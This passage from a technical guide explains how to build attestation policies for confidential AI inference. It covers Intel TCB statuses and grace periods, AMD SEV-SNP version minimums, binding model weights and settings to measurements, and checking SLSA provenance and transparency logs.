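| August 2025 | 11 | 5 | 3 | OutOfDate |
| November 2024 | 9 | 4 | 2 | OutOfDate |

The host doesn't meet the first level because its TDX module is too old, and its newer microcode doesn't make up for that. It meets the second level, so its status is OutOfDate.

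The verifier gets some of the numbers from a certificate that Intel issues for the platform. Intel returns the certificate for the highest level the platform has reached at the time of the request. If the cloud provider patches a host but keeps serving the old certificate, the host will appear to be at a lower level than it is.

### What to do with each status

Intel defines six statuses in the documentation for its Trust Authority service. The last column below is a reasonable decision for a hospital that handles patient data:

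| Status | Meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has the latest patches, and no known advisory applies | Accept, if Intel's data is recent enough |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The platform has the latest patches, but the workload needs a software fix too | Accept only builds that contain the fix for every listed advisory |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The platform has the latest patches, but a hardware setting leaves a vulnerability open | Accept only if someone has reviewed the advisory and approved the setting |
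| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of these problems apply | Apply both tests |
| OutOfDate | The platform lacks the latest patches | Accept only within a grace period |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The platform lacks patches and has a weak setting | Reject, unless someone has approved the setting and the grace period is still running |

The policy should reject any other value, including one that Intel adds later.

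The weak setting is often hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core. Intel also lists integrated graphics and an unlocked voltage control. The hospital can't change these settings on a rented server, so it has to accept the risk described in the advisory or find another host.

A fixed enclave and a vulnerable one get the same SWHardeningNeeded status on the same host, because Intel's data can't show whether an enclave contains the necessary software fix. The hospital has to determine whether the fix is present from the workload's measurement. For each build on its allow-list, it can record which advisories the code addresses.

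Suppose an SGX platform's status comes with two advisories, INTEL-SA-00615 and INTEL-SA-00657. The hospital's records show that build 9a40 has the fixes for both and that build 7c1e has only the first. The policy should accept 9a40 and reject 7c1e. If the policy used a signer rule instead, the hospital would need the software's maker to say which SVN first included both fixes.

### Two valid data sets, up to a year apart

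Intel calls the publication of new patches and new TCB levels a TCB recovery, and numbers each one. It then offers two versions of the verification data. The "early" data includes a recovery as soon as Intel discloses it, and the "standard" data includes it 12 months later. A verifier that doesn't specify a version gets "standard". Intel's *API Specification for PCCS* gives the same default for the local caching service that many data centres would use.

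The dates in Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* show what this default can hide. Recovery 21, which Intel disclosed on 10 February 2026, fixes out-of-bounds reads and writes in the TDX module. On fourth-generation Xeon processors, the fix is in module version 1.5.24. Suppose a provider has a fourth-generation Xeon host with every patch from recovery 20, including module 1.5.16, and never installs 1.5.24. Assume that no configuration or software-hardening advisory affects the host's status.

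| Date | Recovery in the "standard" data | Status with "standard" | Status with "early" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February 2026 | 18 | UpToDate | UpToDate |
| 10 February 2026 | 18 | UpToDate | OutOfDate |
| 13 May 2026 | 19 | UpToDate | OutOfDate |
| 12 August 2026 | 20 | UpToDate | OutOfDate |
| 10 February 2027 | 21 | OutOfDate | OutOfDate |

The default data gives the unpatched host the best possible status for a full year after the vulnerability became public. Intel Trust Authority applies each recovery immediately, so it would mark the same host OutOfDate on the first day. Two hospitals could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same machine because one uses Intel's service and the other runs its own verifier with the default settings.

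Beekman (2025) points out in *Act now* that a dishonest provider could exploit the overlap by supplying the older data set, whose signature is still valid. The gap between the sets used to be at most six weeks, but it grew to six months for the March 2024 recovery and 12 months for the November 2024 recovery. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells attestation software, but the dates on Intel's page support his argument.

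Each data set contains a `tcbEvaluationDataNumber`, which Intel increases with every recovery. Intel also publishes a signed list of recent numbers with their dates. The verifier should fetch this list directly from Intel and reject any data set whose number is lower than the policy allows. It can also request the data for a specific recovery by number, which is useful when several recoveries fall within one 12-month period.

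The default data also delays two notices about old processors:

- INTEL-DOC-10000 means that Intel has stopped providing general security updates. Intel may still offer them for a fee, so the hospital should ask its provider whether it pays for them and start planning a move.
- INTEL-DOC-10001 means that Intel no longer checks the processor for vulnerabilities. The platform can't get a positive status any more, and the hospital shouldn't make an exception for it.

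Each notice does not appear until the first recovery after the relevant date, and then only in the "early" data or the data with the newest number. Until that recovery, a processor that nobody is checking can still have the status UpToDate, so the hospital should keep its own record of the end-of-servicing dates.

### Defining a grace period

Rejecting every OutOfDate host on the day of a recovery could shut down the service, though it would be the safest rule. Cloud providers patch large fleets in stages, and the hospital can't speed this up. A grace period lets the hospital set its own limit instead of inheriting the 12 months in the default data.

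A grace period is the maximum time after Intel discloses a recovery that a policy still accepts platforms without it. The period starts on the disclosure date because attackers can start learning from the recovery then. If a platform lacks several recoveries, the period starts on the date Intel disclosed the earliest of them.

The simplest way to enforce this is to choose which data set the verifier uses. Let $P_n$ be the disclosure date of recovery $n$ and $G$ the grace period. On day $t$, the verifier uses recovery

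$$N(t) = \max\{\,n : P_n + G \le t\,\}$$

and treats OutOfDate as a failure. With a grace period of 60 days, the verifier would use recovery 20 until 10 April 2026 and recovery 21 from 11 April. The host with module 1.5.16 would pass until 10 April and fail the next day.

Other starting dates cause trouble. If the clock starts when the verifier first sees a host that is out of date, every host that joins the service later gets a new allowance. Intel's sample policy counts seven months from the platform's own TCB date, which makes the allowance depend on how often Intel publishes recoveries. Assume that a platform's TCB date is the disclosure date of the last recovery it has:

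| Platform has | Platform lacks | Seven months end on | Time allowed after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery 19 (13 May 2025) | Recovery 20 (12 August 2025) | 13 December 2025 | 123 days |
| Recovery 20 (12 August 2025) | Recovery 21 (10 February 2026) | 12 March 2026 | 30 days |

If the next recovery came eight months after the last one, there would be no grace period at all.

According to a comment in the sample policy's code, a platform must pass both the status test and the date test, but the code accepts a platform that passes either one. The code matches the description above it, so the comment is wrong. An operator who changed the code to match the comment would remove the grace period and start rejecting fully patched hosts seven months after their TCB date. Even without that change, the date test ignores the status, so it accepts OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded as well as OutOfDate.

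The grace period should be longer for patches that are harder to install. Recovery 21 needs only a new TDX module, which a host can load without restarting if its hypervisor supports this. Several fixes in recovery 20 need a new BIOS from the server's manufacturer. The hospital might allow 30 days for a new module and 90 days for a new BIOS, but no grace period once someone has published a working attack.

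The party that has to install the patch shouldn't set the grace period. Intel describes one method in which the owner of the local cache delays loading new data, which it says is practical only for platform owners. In its guide to the Appraisal Engine, a tool for applying policies, Intel (2024) also suggests that the cloud provider should generally write the platform policy, and tells end users that they don't need to. That makes sense for a company that uses its own servers, but a hospital that rents servers would be letting the provider set its own deadline for patching.

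### When Intel's data or tools are wrong

A host can fail appraisal even though its owner has done everything required. In mid-May 2025, Intel published data for recovery 19 that was too strict. According to *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* by Scott_R_Intel, it required a BIOS update on some platforms where loading new microcode from the operating system should have been enough. Intel scheduled a correction for 8 August for three groups of processors, including the Ice Lake Xeons, and said that others would follow later. The problem mostly affected cautious verifiers, because it occurred only for those that used the "early" data or asked for number 19.

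After the correction, providers still had to obtain new platform certificates, and anyone with a cache had to refresh it. In a case like this, the hospital can compare the host's patches with Intel's table of affected processors. If the patches are sufficient, it can make an exception with an expiry date for that processor type and recovery number. Switching the whole policy back to "standard" would also fix the outage, but it would hide every other recent vulnerability.

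Intel's verification library had the opposite fault, since it left out information that might have caused a rejection. The library is part of Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), Intel's software for producing and checking evidence. According to Intel's recovery page, the list of advisories could omit those for the TDX module. The status and TCB date were still correct.

This affects any policy that uses the list. The SWHardeningNeeded rule above checks whether a build fixes every listed advisory, so a missing advisory makes it easier to pass. A policy that rejects particular advisories would have the same weakness. Intel released the fix in DCAP 1.24 in late 2025. In August 2026, Intel (2026) issued a security advisory, INTEL-SA-01421, because versions 1.14 to 1.23 omitted security-relevant information. The advisory doesn't specify what was missing, but the library and the fixed version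 are the same, so it almost certainly describes the same fault. An operator should treat 1.24 as the minimum version for the verifier itself.

### AMD's four sets of version numbers

An AMD report covers four components: the security processor's boot loader, its operating system (often labelled TEE), the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, describes four sets of version numbers for them:

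| Value | What it records |
|---|---|
| Current | The versions that are running now |
| Committed | The oldest versions to which the host can still return |
| Launch | The versions that were running when this VM started |
| Reported | The versions that the host chooses to present to guests |

Three of these always follow a rule:

$$\text{reported} \le \text{committed} \le \text{current}$$

The gaps between the current, committed and reported values let a provider try an update before committing to it. Suppose the SEV-SNP firmware moves from 23 to 24. After installation, the current value is 24, but the committed and reported values are still 23, and the provider can go back to 23 if something breaks. Committing the update raises the committed value to 24 and prevents a return to 23. The provider can then raise the reported value when its customers are ready.

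A policy shouldn't rely on the current value, because the host may return to the committed version a minute later. Powell calls the current value informational and suggests using the committed value to decide whether a platform has the fixes a customer cares about.

The minimum should also apply to the reported value, because the chip derives its signing key from the reported versions and an internal secret. Firmware can compute the keys for older versions but not for newer ones. An attacker who has taken over old firmware could write any number in the committed field, but could sign only with a key that AMD has certified for an old version. If the reported value meets the minimum, then by the rule above the committed and current values do too.

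However, this rejects a host that has the fix but still reports its old version. The provider can solve that by raising the reported value, so the stricter check seems worth it.

The launch value needs its own minimum because the rule doesn't cover it. If a VM starts on vulnerable firmware and the provider updates the host while the VM is running, the other three values can all pass even though an attacker may already have read the VM's memory. The hospital should restart such a VM and give it new secrets.

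### Turning an AMD bulletin into a policy

In February 2025, AMD published bulletin AMD-SB-3019 about a flaw that Google researchers had found. The processor didn't verify microcode signatures properly, so a host administrator could load malicious microcode and break the protection of a confidential VM. For the SEV-SNP firmware component, the bulletin gives a minimum of 0x18 on Milan, AMD's third-generation EPYC server processor, and 0x17 on Genoa, the fourth generation. It also gives a minimum microcode revision for each model.

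The report contains only the last byte of the microcode revision. Milan's revision 0x0A0011DB therefore becomes a minimum of 0xDB, or 219. A later bulletin, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, raises the microcode minimums:

| Processor | SEV-SNP firmware, AMD-SB-3019 | Microcode, AMD-SB-3019 | Microcode, later bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 0x18 (24) | 0xDB (219) | 0xDE (222) |
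| Milan-X | 0x18 (24) | 0x44 (68) | 0x47 (71) |
| Genoa | 0x17 (23) | 0x54 (84) | 0x56 (86) |
| Genoa-X | 0x17 (23) | 0x4F (79) | 0x51 (81) |
| Bergamo | 0x17 (23) | 0x19 (25) | 0x1B (27) |

For each processor, the policy should set each component's minimum to the highest one given in any bulletin. A single minimum for the whole fleet doesn't work, because requiring SEV-SNP firmware 0x18 everywhere would reject a Genoa host that has the fix, while requiring 0x17 would accept a Milan host that lacks it.

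The microcode numbers are even less comparable. If a policy treated Milan and Milan-X as one product and used 0x47 as the minimum for both, it would accept very old microcode on Milan. Their processor identifiers differ only in the last digit, so the policy has to check that digit too.

The later bulletin also omits the 0x prefix from its hexadecimal attestation values, for example writing "56" for Genoa. An operator who enters that as a decimal number sets the minimum to 56 instead of 86. The policy would then silently accept microcode 84, which lacks the later fix.

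Red Hat's *The TCB versions did NOT match on Milan*, a bug report, is a good test of these rules. A tester ran a program that checks whether a host is ready for SEV-SNP, and it failed because the platform's versions differed from the reported ones:

| Component | Minimum, AMD-SB-3019 | Platform value | Reported value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEV-SNP firmware | 24 | 24 | 23 | The platform value passes and the reported value fails |
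| Microcode | 219 | 213 | 213 | Both fail |

AMD's rule allows the reported value to be lower, so the difference between 24 and 23 isn't a sign of tampering. According to the host's log, Linux had updated the SEV-SNP firmware during startup, which may explain why the reported value was still 23. A policy that checks the reported value should still reject the host until that value reaches 24.

However, the microcode is the bigger problem. The tester cited AMD-SB-3019 because the firmware value matched its minimum of 24, but the same log shows microcode revision 0x0A0011D5, which is too old. Raising the reported value to 24 would stop the tool's warning but leave the host without the microcode fix.

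### A fix without a new version number

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), bulletin AMD-SB-3033, describes a flaw that could let an attacker run code on the security processor. AMD delivered the fix for Milan in December 2025 without changing the boot loader's version, so customers can't use the version numbers to confirm that the fix is installed. The bulletin tells them to check bit 5 of the attestation report's platform information field instead.

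A policy with only minimum versions can't be used to check whether a Milan host has this fix, so it also needs a rule that bit 5 is set. Bits are usually numbered from 0, so the rule tests the field against 0x20. The same field shows whether features such as simultaneous multithreading, AMD's equivalent of hyper-threading, are on.

AMD says the attack requires physical access to the machine, which SEV-SNP was not designed to resist, and calls the fix an additional defence. A hospital that worries about the provider's data-centre staff should require the bit anyway. Others can reasonably start with a warning and enforce the rule once most of the provider's hosts pass.

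### Forged versions on EPYC Milan

All of AMD's minimums depend on the secret from which each chip derives its signing keys. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted that secret from EPYC Milan processors using only software. Anyone who has a chip's secret can forge a valid report for that chip with any firmware version and launch measurement, so raising the minimum doesn't help.

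AMD describes the issue in milder terms. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), it calls the first part of the attack a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and that is impossible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. In a reply printed by Shen and Qin, AMD saw no need to act on the extraction itself, because the extraction depends on that earlier attack.

AMD's description may be accurate for a machine that runs modern firmware, but that isn't enough for a customer who distrusts the host. Version-bound keys exist to protect customers even if the host has run old, vulnerable firmware. The secret is permanent, so once someone has extracted it, no firmware update can make that chip's reports trustworthy again. A remote verifier cannot check a chip's history.

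A hospital that wants protection from the host's operator should therefore reject Milan processors, whatever versions they report. Shen and Qin demonstrated the extraction only on Milan, so their result doesn't justify dropping the minimums for Genoa and later processors. If the hospital trusts the operator and mainly fears other tenants, it could keep using Milan for less sensitive work.

In that case, the policy should also list the identifiers of the expected chips. Asad and colleagues explain that the secret differs from chip to chip, but a report forged with any Milan chip, including one that the attacker bought second-hand, would verify against AMD's certificates. The list blocks reports forged with other chips, but it can't block a report forged with the secret of a listed chip.

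## Deciding which weights, inference code and settings may run

The processor, firmware and GPU can all pass appraisal while the service runs a different model from the one the hospital chose, or copies every prompt to a log. To rule that out, the policy also needs reference values for the weights, the inference code and the settings.

### Three allow-lists for one service

Suppose a company licenses secret weights to the cloud service that the hospital uses. The company wants to protect its weights, the hospital wants to protect its patients' notes, and an auditor investigating a faulty summary wants to know which model wrote it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* splits the first two roles similarly. The model provider defines the serving code and the approved measurements, and the data owner decides what data may enter the service and what the service may log or keep.

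If each party considers only its own concern, their allow-lists differ. Here they are for four invented builds of the inference server:

| Build | Behaviour | Company | Hospital | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4f20 | Keeps prompts and weights inside the VM and records which model answered | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 81cd | Also sends prompts to the operator's log | Accept | Reject | Accept |
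| b6e3 | Also lets an administrator save the weights to disk | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 2a97 | Switches to a smaller model at busy times without recording it | Accept | Accept | Reject |

Only 4f20 satisfies everyone. The hospital shouldn't adopt the company's list, even if the company is honest, because a list written to protect weights may well include 81cd.

The auditor's list also has to be usable months later. The hospital's proxy can discard the evidence once a note has been sent, but an auditor needs a record for each answer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes such a record for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. For each application, the confidential environment signs a bundle that links the hash of the original file, the hash of the cleaned-up text the model received, the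 measurement of the model and scoring rubric, and the output. The auditor can then check which model and rubric produced a score without seeing either. This check works only if someone keeps the old reference values, since a measurement from March is hard to interpret with a list that covers only December's builds.

### How a container enters the evidence

One VM image can run many different containers, so the rules for a particular container have to reach the VM separately. According to slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, the usual solution is to supply them at launch as configuration that the hardware evidence covers. Edgeless Systems' *Policies* explains how this works in Contrast, the company's software for confidential containers:

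1. Before deployment, a tool reads the files that describe the service and writes a container policy. The policy lists the digest of each permitted image, its arguments and its environment variables. The owner has to run this tool on a trusted machine.
2. The host starts the VM and puts the SHA-256 hash of the document containing the policy into HOST_DATA on SEV-SNP or MRCONFIGID on TDX. As in the earlier TDX example, software in the VM checks the document against that field before any container starts.
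3. The agent that starts containers downloads an image only if its digest matches the policy. It also checks the host's later requests against the policy.

The verifier follows the same chain with three comparisons, which *Attestable Audit* sets out. The values are invented:

| What the verifier compares | Approved value | What could go wrong without the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | c2d9 | The host starts an agent that ignores the policy |
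| HOST_DATA or MRCONFIGID | 5be1 | The host supplies a policy that permits any container |
| Image digest inside the policy | 4f20 | The policy permits a build that nobody has reviewed |

Changing one argument in the policy changes 5be1 but not c2d9, so the operator can keep the same VM image. On TDX, the verifier has to allow for padding, because MRCONFIGID is 16 bytes longer than a SHA-256 hash.

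Some platforms record the policy elsewhere. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes AMD machines on Azure, where the launch measurement covers Microsoft's paravisor firmware. There, the vTPM's PCR8 covers the container policy, and PCR9 covers the initial RAM disk and the kernel's command line, which contains the system disk's root hash.

Contrast's policies block extra processes, extra environment variables and changed arguments. However, Edgeless Systems says the host can still omit a container, start containers in a different order, or drop environment variables that the policy lists. It also says the agent doesn't check the contents of mounted volumes, apart from the container's root volume.

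These gaps matter if a protection depends on something the host can leave out. Suppose a separate container removes patients' names from the logs, or prompt logging is off only because of a variable such as `LOG_PROMPTS=false`. The host could omit either one and still pass all three comparisons. The server should have logging off by default and refuse requests until the containers it depends on are running. Weights on a mounted volume need a separate check.

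### Binding the weights

The inference server can hash the weights and record the result in a runtime register before it accepts requests. SEV-SNP has no runtime register of its own, so this method needs a vTPM there. The server has to hash the same bytes it loads. If it reads the file once for hashing and again for loading, a malicious host can change the disk between the two reads.

Hashing a large checkpoint, the set of files that holds a model's weights, takes a noticeable amount of time. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, occupies 554 GB in tests by Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in confidential VMs. If one processor core hashes 2 GB per second, the calculation takes

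$$554 \div 2 = 277 \text{ seconds}$$

or more than four and a half minutes at every start. Large checkpoints usually consist of many files, so several cores can share the work until the disk becomes the bottleneck.

A disk with a verified hash tree, like the read-only system disk in the section on guest images, avoids this separate pass. Tinfoil's open-source tool, Modelwrap, packs the weights into a read-only image and computes a 32-byte root hash. Packing Kimi K2 took 13 minutes 25 seconds, but each version of a model has to be packed only once.

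Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) uses SHA-256 and 4,096-byte blocks. Kimi K2 fills about 135 million data blocks. Each block of the hash tree holds 128 hashes, so four levels reach a single root. The tree adds only about 0.8%, or 4.4 GB, to the image.

Checking each block only when the server reads it spreads the hashing over the whole load and skips any part of the disk that the server never uses. It also catches changes that the host makes after the VM has started.

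The check makes the weights load more slowly. Tinfoil measured an increase in loading time of about 80% on a fast disk when none of the data was cached, so a load that normally takes 3 minutes would take about 5 minutes 24 seconds. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the check no longer affects speed.

The evidence still has to cover the root hash. In Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture*, a public configuration file contains the root hash, and the kernel's command line contains the hash of that file. The launch measurement covers the command line, so it also covers weights that the VM hasn't read yet. The policy should also pin the model's path in the server's start command, or the server could load different weights from another disk.

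A signed model manifest instead uses one signature over the hashes of all the files in a checkpoint. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends signing as part of the training pipeline, using a short-lived certificate tied to the identity of the developer or the training job. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) lets the model's users decide which signers to trust. The hospital could accept every model that the company signs, but old releases would still verify, which is the usual drawback of a signer rule.

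In the RFC's terms, a manifest supplies reference values, not evidence. It identifies the files the company released, but measured code still has to establish which files the server loaded. Tinfoil decided not to rely on signatures alone because a malicious hypervisor could change the disk after the signature check. The company can combine the two methods by signing the root hash and having the kernel enforce it.

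### Identifying secret weights

The company can publish the root hash of its secret weights without revealing them, since nobody can work out billions of parameters from 32 bytes. The hospital can then confirm that every server uses the same weights, and that they haven't changed since its evaluation of the model. The hash doesn't show what the model can do or whether it is the one the company advertised.

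Someone who can examine the weights has to supply that information. *Attestable Audit* proposes running automated tests on a secret artifact, such as a set of weights, inside a confidential environment, which then signs the results together with the artifact's hash. The company could run many tests and show only the good results, so the hospital should specify which tests it requires.

Modelwrap mixes the model's name and revision into the hash tree, so identical weight files that a company publishes under two names have different root hashes. An auditor who sees a new root hash should ask what changed before concluding that the company replaced the model.

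Hashes are much worse at hiding short or predictable content. A settings file with ten on/off options has only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible versions, and anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. A system prompt based on a known template may be guessable too. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value before hashing and giving that value only to people allowed to see the file.

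### Settings that code and weights don't determine

For each setting, the policy can pin an exact value, bound it by accepting any value within limits that measured code enforces, or leave it free. These choices would suit the hospital:

| Setting | What it can change | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Debug access | Whether an administrator can run commands beside decrypted notes | Pin to off |
| Logging | Whether prompts leave the VM in log messages | Bound to approved message patterns |
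| Outbound network rules | Where the server can send data | Pin the list of destinations |
| System prompt | The model's standing instructions | Pin, or leave free if the model has no tools and nobody will audit its answers |
| Adapters (small sets of extra weights) | The model's behaviour | Pin their hashes and turn off loading at runtime |
| Quantization (storing weights at lower precision) | The quality of the answers | Pin |
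| Tool permissions | What the model can send to other services | Bound the tools, the number of calls and their length |
| Environment variables | Almost anything, including which code loads | Bound to named variables and permitted values |
| Number of worker threads | Mostly speed | Leave free |

Debug access may be on by default. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns against using the default container policy in production because it is permissive. At a minimum, operators must disable `ExecProcessRequest`, which lets a cluster administrator run commands inside a container.

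Quantization is easy to overlook. A checkpoint that the company has already quantized has its own hash, but some servers can quantize the weights while loading them. The files on disk then still match the approved hash, and the change appears only in the server's start options.

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) shows how to limit logging. The service runs AI features such as message summaries in confidential VMs. Its measured image lists permitted message patterns, and a filter blocks all other text log messages. Logs can leave the VM without restriction until it generates the key for users' connections, which helps diagnose failed starts. The VM can't return to this phase afterwards.

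Meta also limits web search. The model may send up to five queries for each user prompt, each with at most 100 characters, and the queries leave the VM as plain text. That total of 500 characters is enough for a patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis, so the hospital should turn such a tool off for patient notes, however tight the limits are.

*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes vulnerabilities that include one caused by environment variables. Before the service launched, the firm found that the VM loaded a file of these variables after the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have set `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes Linux load an extra library into a program, and used that library to copy messages without causing attestation to fail.

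Meta now restricts the characters in these environment variables and checks for dangerous ones such as `LD_PRELOAD`. A list of permitted names would be stricter because it would also exclude dangerous variables nobody has thought of. Such a list can't always fix every value, because Kubernetes, which schedules the containers, adds variables that depend on the cluster. The FOSDEM slides suggest accepting those variables by pattern.

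Secrets don't belong in these variables either. Contrast attaches the policy to the container's deployment record, and anyone with permission to read that record can read the values.

The host's virtual hardware tables are also settings. Trail of Bits found that the WhatsApp measurement omitted these tables, so a malicious hypervisor could have used them to describe fake devices with access to the VM's memory. Meta changed the boot process so that altered tables change the measurement.

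### What three services let outsiders check

Tinfoil, Meta and Cohere all document their attestation in detail, but an outsider can check different things about each service:

| Service | Code | Weights | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Anyone can read the security-critical source and rebuild the VM image | Anyone can recompute the root hash of a public model, but a private model has only a stable hash | A public file lists the weights, containers and resources |
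| Meta's Private Processing | Eligible researchers can inspect the binaries | Meta keeps models private and logs their digests | Researchers can inspect the log filters, but Meta keeps system prompts private and logs their digests |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Cohere publishes the source of the VM image and workload for rebuilding | Cohere says that changing the model changes the measurements | Cohere publishes the container policy and the appraisal policy |

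Tinfoil's service gives outsiders the most direct check on weights. It pins each public model to a specific revision on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and records which version of the packing format it used. Anyone with this information can download the model, run Modelwrap and compare root hashes. This would expose a provider that had substituted a quantized copy to save money.

A customer's software verifies Tinfoil's router, which then verifies the VM that runs the model. The router's measured code specifies which public repository each model must come from and accepts that repository's latest release. A customer who checks only the router therefore accepts whichever weights the repository released last, much as under a signer rule. A hospital that wants one fixed model should fetch the router's list of current releases and measurements over the verified connection and compare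 its model's entry with its own allow-list.

Outsiders can learn a lot about the code in Meta's service but very little about the model. Meta says that its private artifacts include no code, and it loads models in a format that contains only weights, so nobody can hide a program in a secret model file. But Trail of Bits reports that making the VM images fully reproducible remains difficult, so researchers mostly have to study the binaries. NCC Group (2025), which also reviewed the service, confirms that Cloudflare logs hashes of the prompts. Users can turn on reports that record the attestation data along with the messages and responses, which an auditor can then examine.

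Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* makes a similar commitment for Apple's AI service on Google Cloud. Apple will publish all the binaries and give security researchers access to live machines in a research mode. The announcement doesn't explain how an outsider could identify the weights.

Cohere's service is still in beta. Its *Security Model* acknowledges that some platform firmware is closed source, although Cohere's own code is open. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that any change to the model changes the measurements, but its attestation guides don't specify which measurement covers the weights. The hospital should ask Cohere which one does, and what value to expect for the model, before it relies on the service to keep a particular model in place. Cohere includes an attestation certificate with every response, and the hospital should store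 it with the summary in case an auditor later asks which environment produced the summary.

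## Checking where a reference value came from

Whoever can add a hash to the allow-list can approve any program. Suppose an attacker takes over the account of the hospital employee who maintains the list and adds e208, the hash of an inference server that copies prompts to an outside address. The server's evidence is genuine, the verifier finds e208 on the list, and the proxy sends the patient's notes. The attacker tampered only with the list, so no check on the evidence would detect the attack.

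The hospital can limit this power by accepting a hash only if it comes with provenance, a signed record of the source, builder and steps that produced the file. It can also require the hash to appear in a transparency log, a public append-only record, so that nobody can approve a program in secret. The attacker would then have to get the malicious server through the company's build system and publish its hash. The verifier has to enforce both rules from a place the list's maintainer can't edit, or the attacker will remove them first.

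### What a provenance record contains

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for provenance records and for the systems that produce them. Its current version is 1.2. Here is a simplified record for one release of the inference server, with SLSA's field names and invented values:

| Field | Value | What the hospital checks |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Container digest 4f20 | It is the digest that the hospital is about to approve |
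| `buildType` | A GitHub Actions workflow | The hospital knows how to interpret this type's parameters |
| `externalParameters` | The company's repository, branch `main` | Both are as expected, and there are no other parameters |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Source commit 7d3a, and the libraries used | An examiner has reviewed this commit |
| `builder.id` | The build platform's identifier | The platform is on the hospital's list |
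| `invocationId` | Run 5512 | The run finished successfully |
| Signature around the record | The platform's signing identity | This signer may sign for this builder |

The last check matters because a valid signature from the wrong party doesn't establish where a reference value came from. Under SLSA, consumers should accept only specific pairs of signer and builder. For example, they should accept GitHub's signature for its own build service but not for Google's.

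External parameters are those the platform's customers can set, so the hospital has to check all of them. A parameter such as `log_prompts=true` could turn reviewed source code into a server the hospital would never accept, so a verifier should reject any external parameter it doesn't recognise. The platform sets the internal parameters, which the hospital can ignore because it already trusts the platform.

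`resolvedDependencies` lists the source revision as a commit, which identifies one version of the code, because a branch such as `main` can point to different code over time. The list of dependencies is best effort even at SLSA's highest build level, so a build may have used a vulnerable library that isn't on the list.

### What each build level adds

SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
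|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | A provenance record, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Changes to the file after the build |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

An attacker can forge an L1 record by writing a false one. Forging an L2 record requires some control over what runs during the build, and forging an L3 record requires exploiting a vulnerability in the platform.

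A record's level depends entirely on `builder.id`, so the hospital needs its own list of the level each platform meets. It should also find out what the identifier covers. On GitHub, developers currently reach L3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. According to SLSA (2026), this moves trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow, so the hospital's policy should name that workflow.

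Even an L3 record can describe a faithful build of malicious source code. SLSA 1.2 therefore has a separate Source Track, which records how a commit was created, including who was involved and whether it met the review requirements. A policy can require both kinds of record, so that an attacker who breaks into the repository also has to get past the company's reviewers.

Checking all of this for every release is a lot of work for one hospital. SLSA reduces that work with the verification summary, in which a trusted verifier signs its conclusion after examining the records. If the company's 200 customers all trusted one auditor, each would have only one signature to check, but a mistake by the auditor would affect all 200.

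### From the record to the launch measurement

The digest in a provenance record usually doesn't appear in the evidence. For a container, the container policy from the previous section connects the two. The record covers container 4f20, the policy document permits it, and the evidence contains the document's hash, 5be1. The hospital should hash the policy document and check that the result is 5be1, instead of relying on the hash the company gives it.

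An image built for several types of processor has one digest for the whole set and a separate one for each type. The record and the policy have to refer to the same digest, or a correct image will fail the comparison.

A disk file takes more steps:

1. Hash the downloaded disk file and look for the result in the record's `subject` field.
2. Compute the disk's root hash from that same file, and put it in the kernel's command line.
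3. Check the records for the guest firmware, kernel and initial RAM disk in the same way as the disk's.
4. Run the measurement calculator on these files for each machine size, and add the results to the allow-list.

If the root hash in step 2 comes from the company's release page, the provenance could describe one disk and the launch measurement another, and every signature would still be valid.

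If the company won't release the files, it can treat the calculation as a second build with its own record. The `subject` field would list the launch measurements, one for each machine size, and `resolvedDependencies` would list the digests of the firmware, kernel, RAM disk and disk image. The hospital should reject the record if any of these four inputs is missing, since SLSA doesn't guarantee that `resolvedDependencies` is complete. The hospital also has to trust the builder to have run the calculator correctly.

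### Inclusion and consistency proofs

Provenance shows how a file was built, but a company could still produce a special build for one customer, with a valid record that nobody else sees. A transparency log makes this harder by giving everyone the same list of releases.

Most logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. The log hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. The operator signs the root, which changes if any entry changes.

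An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree without requiring the verifier to download the rest. Suppose the log has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and the hospital wants to check the last. It hashes the entry to get $h_7$, and the log supplies three other hashes: $h_6$, $h_{45}$ and $h_{0123}$, where $h_{45}$ covers entries 4 and 5, and so on. The hospital then computes

$$h_{67} = H(h_6 \parallel h_7), \quad h_{4567} = H(h_{45} \parallel h_{67}), \quad \text{root} = H(h_{0123} \parallel h_{4567})$$

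and compares the result with the signed root. (Real logs also put a different byte in front of entries and pairs before hashing, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.)

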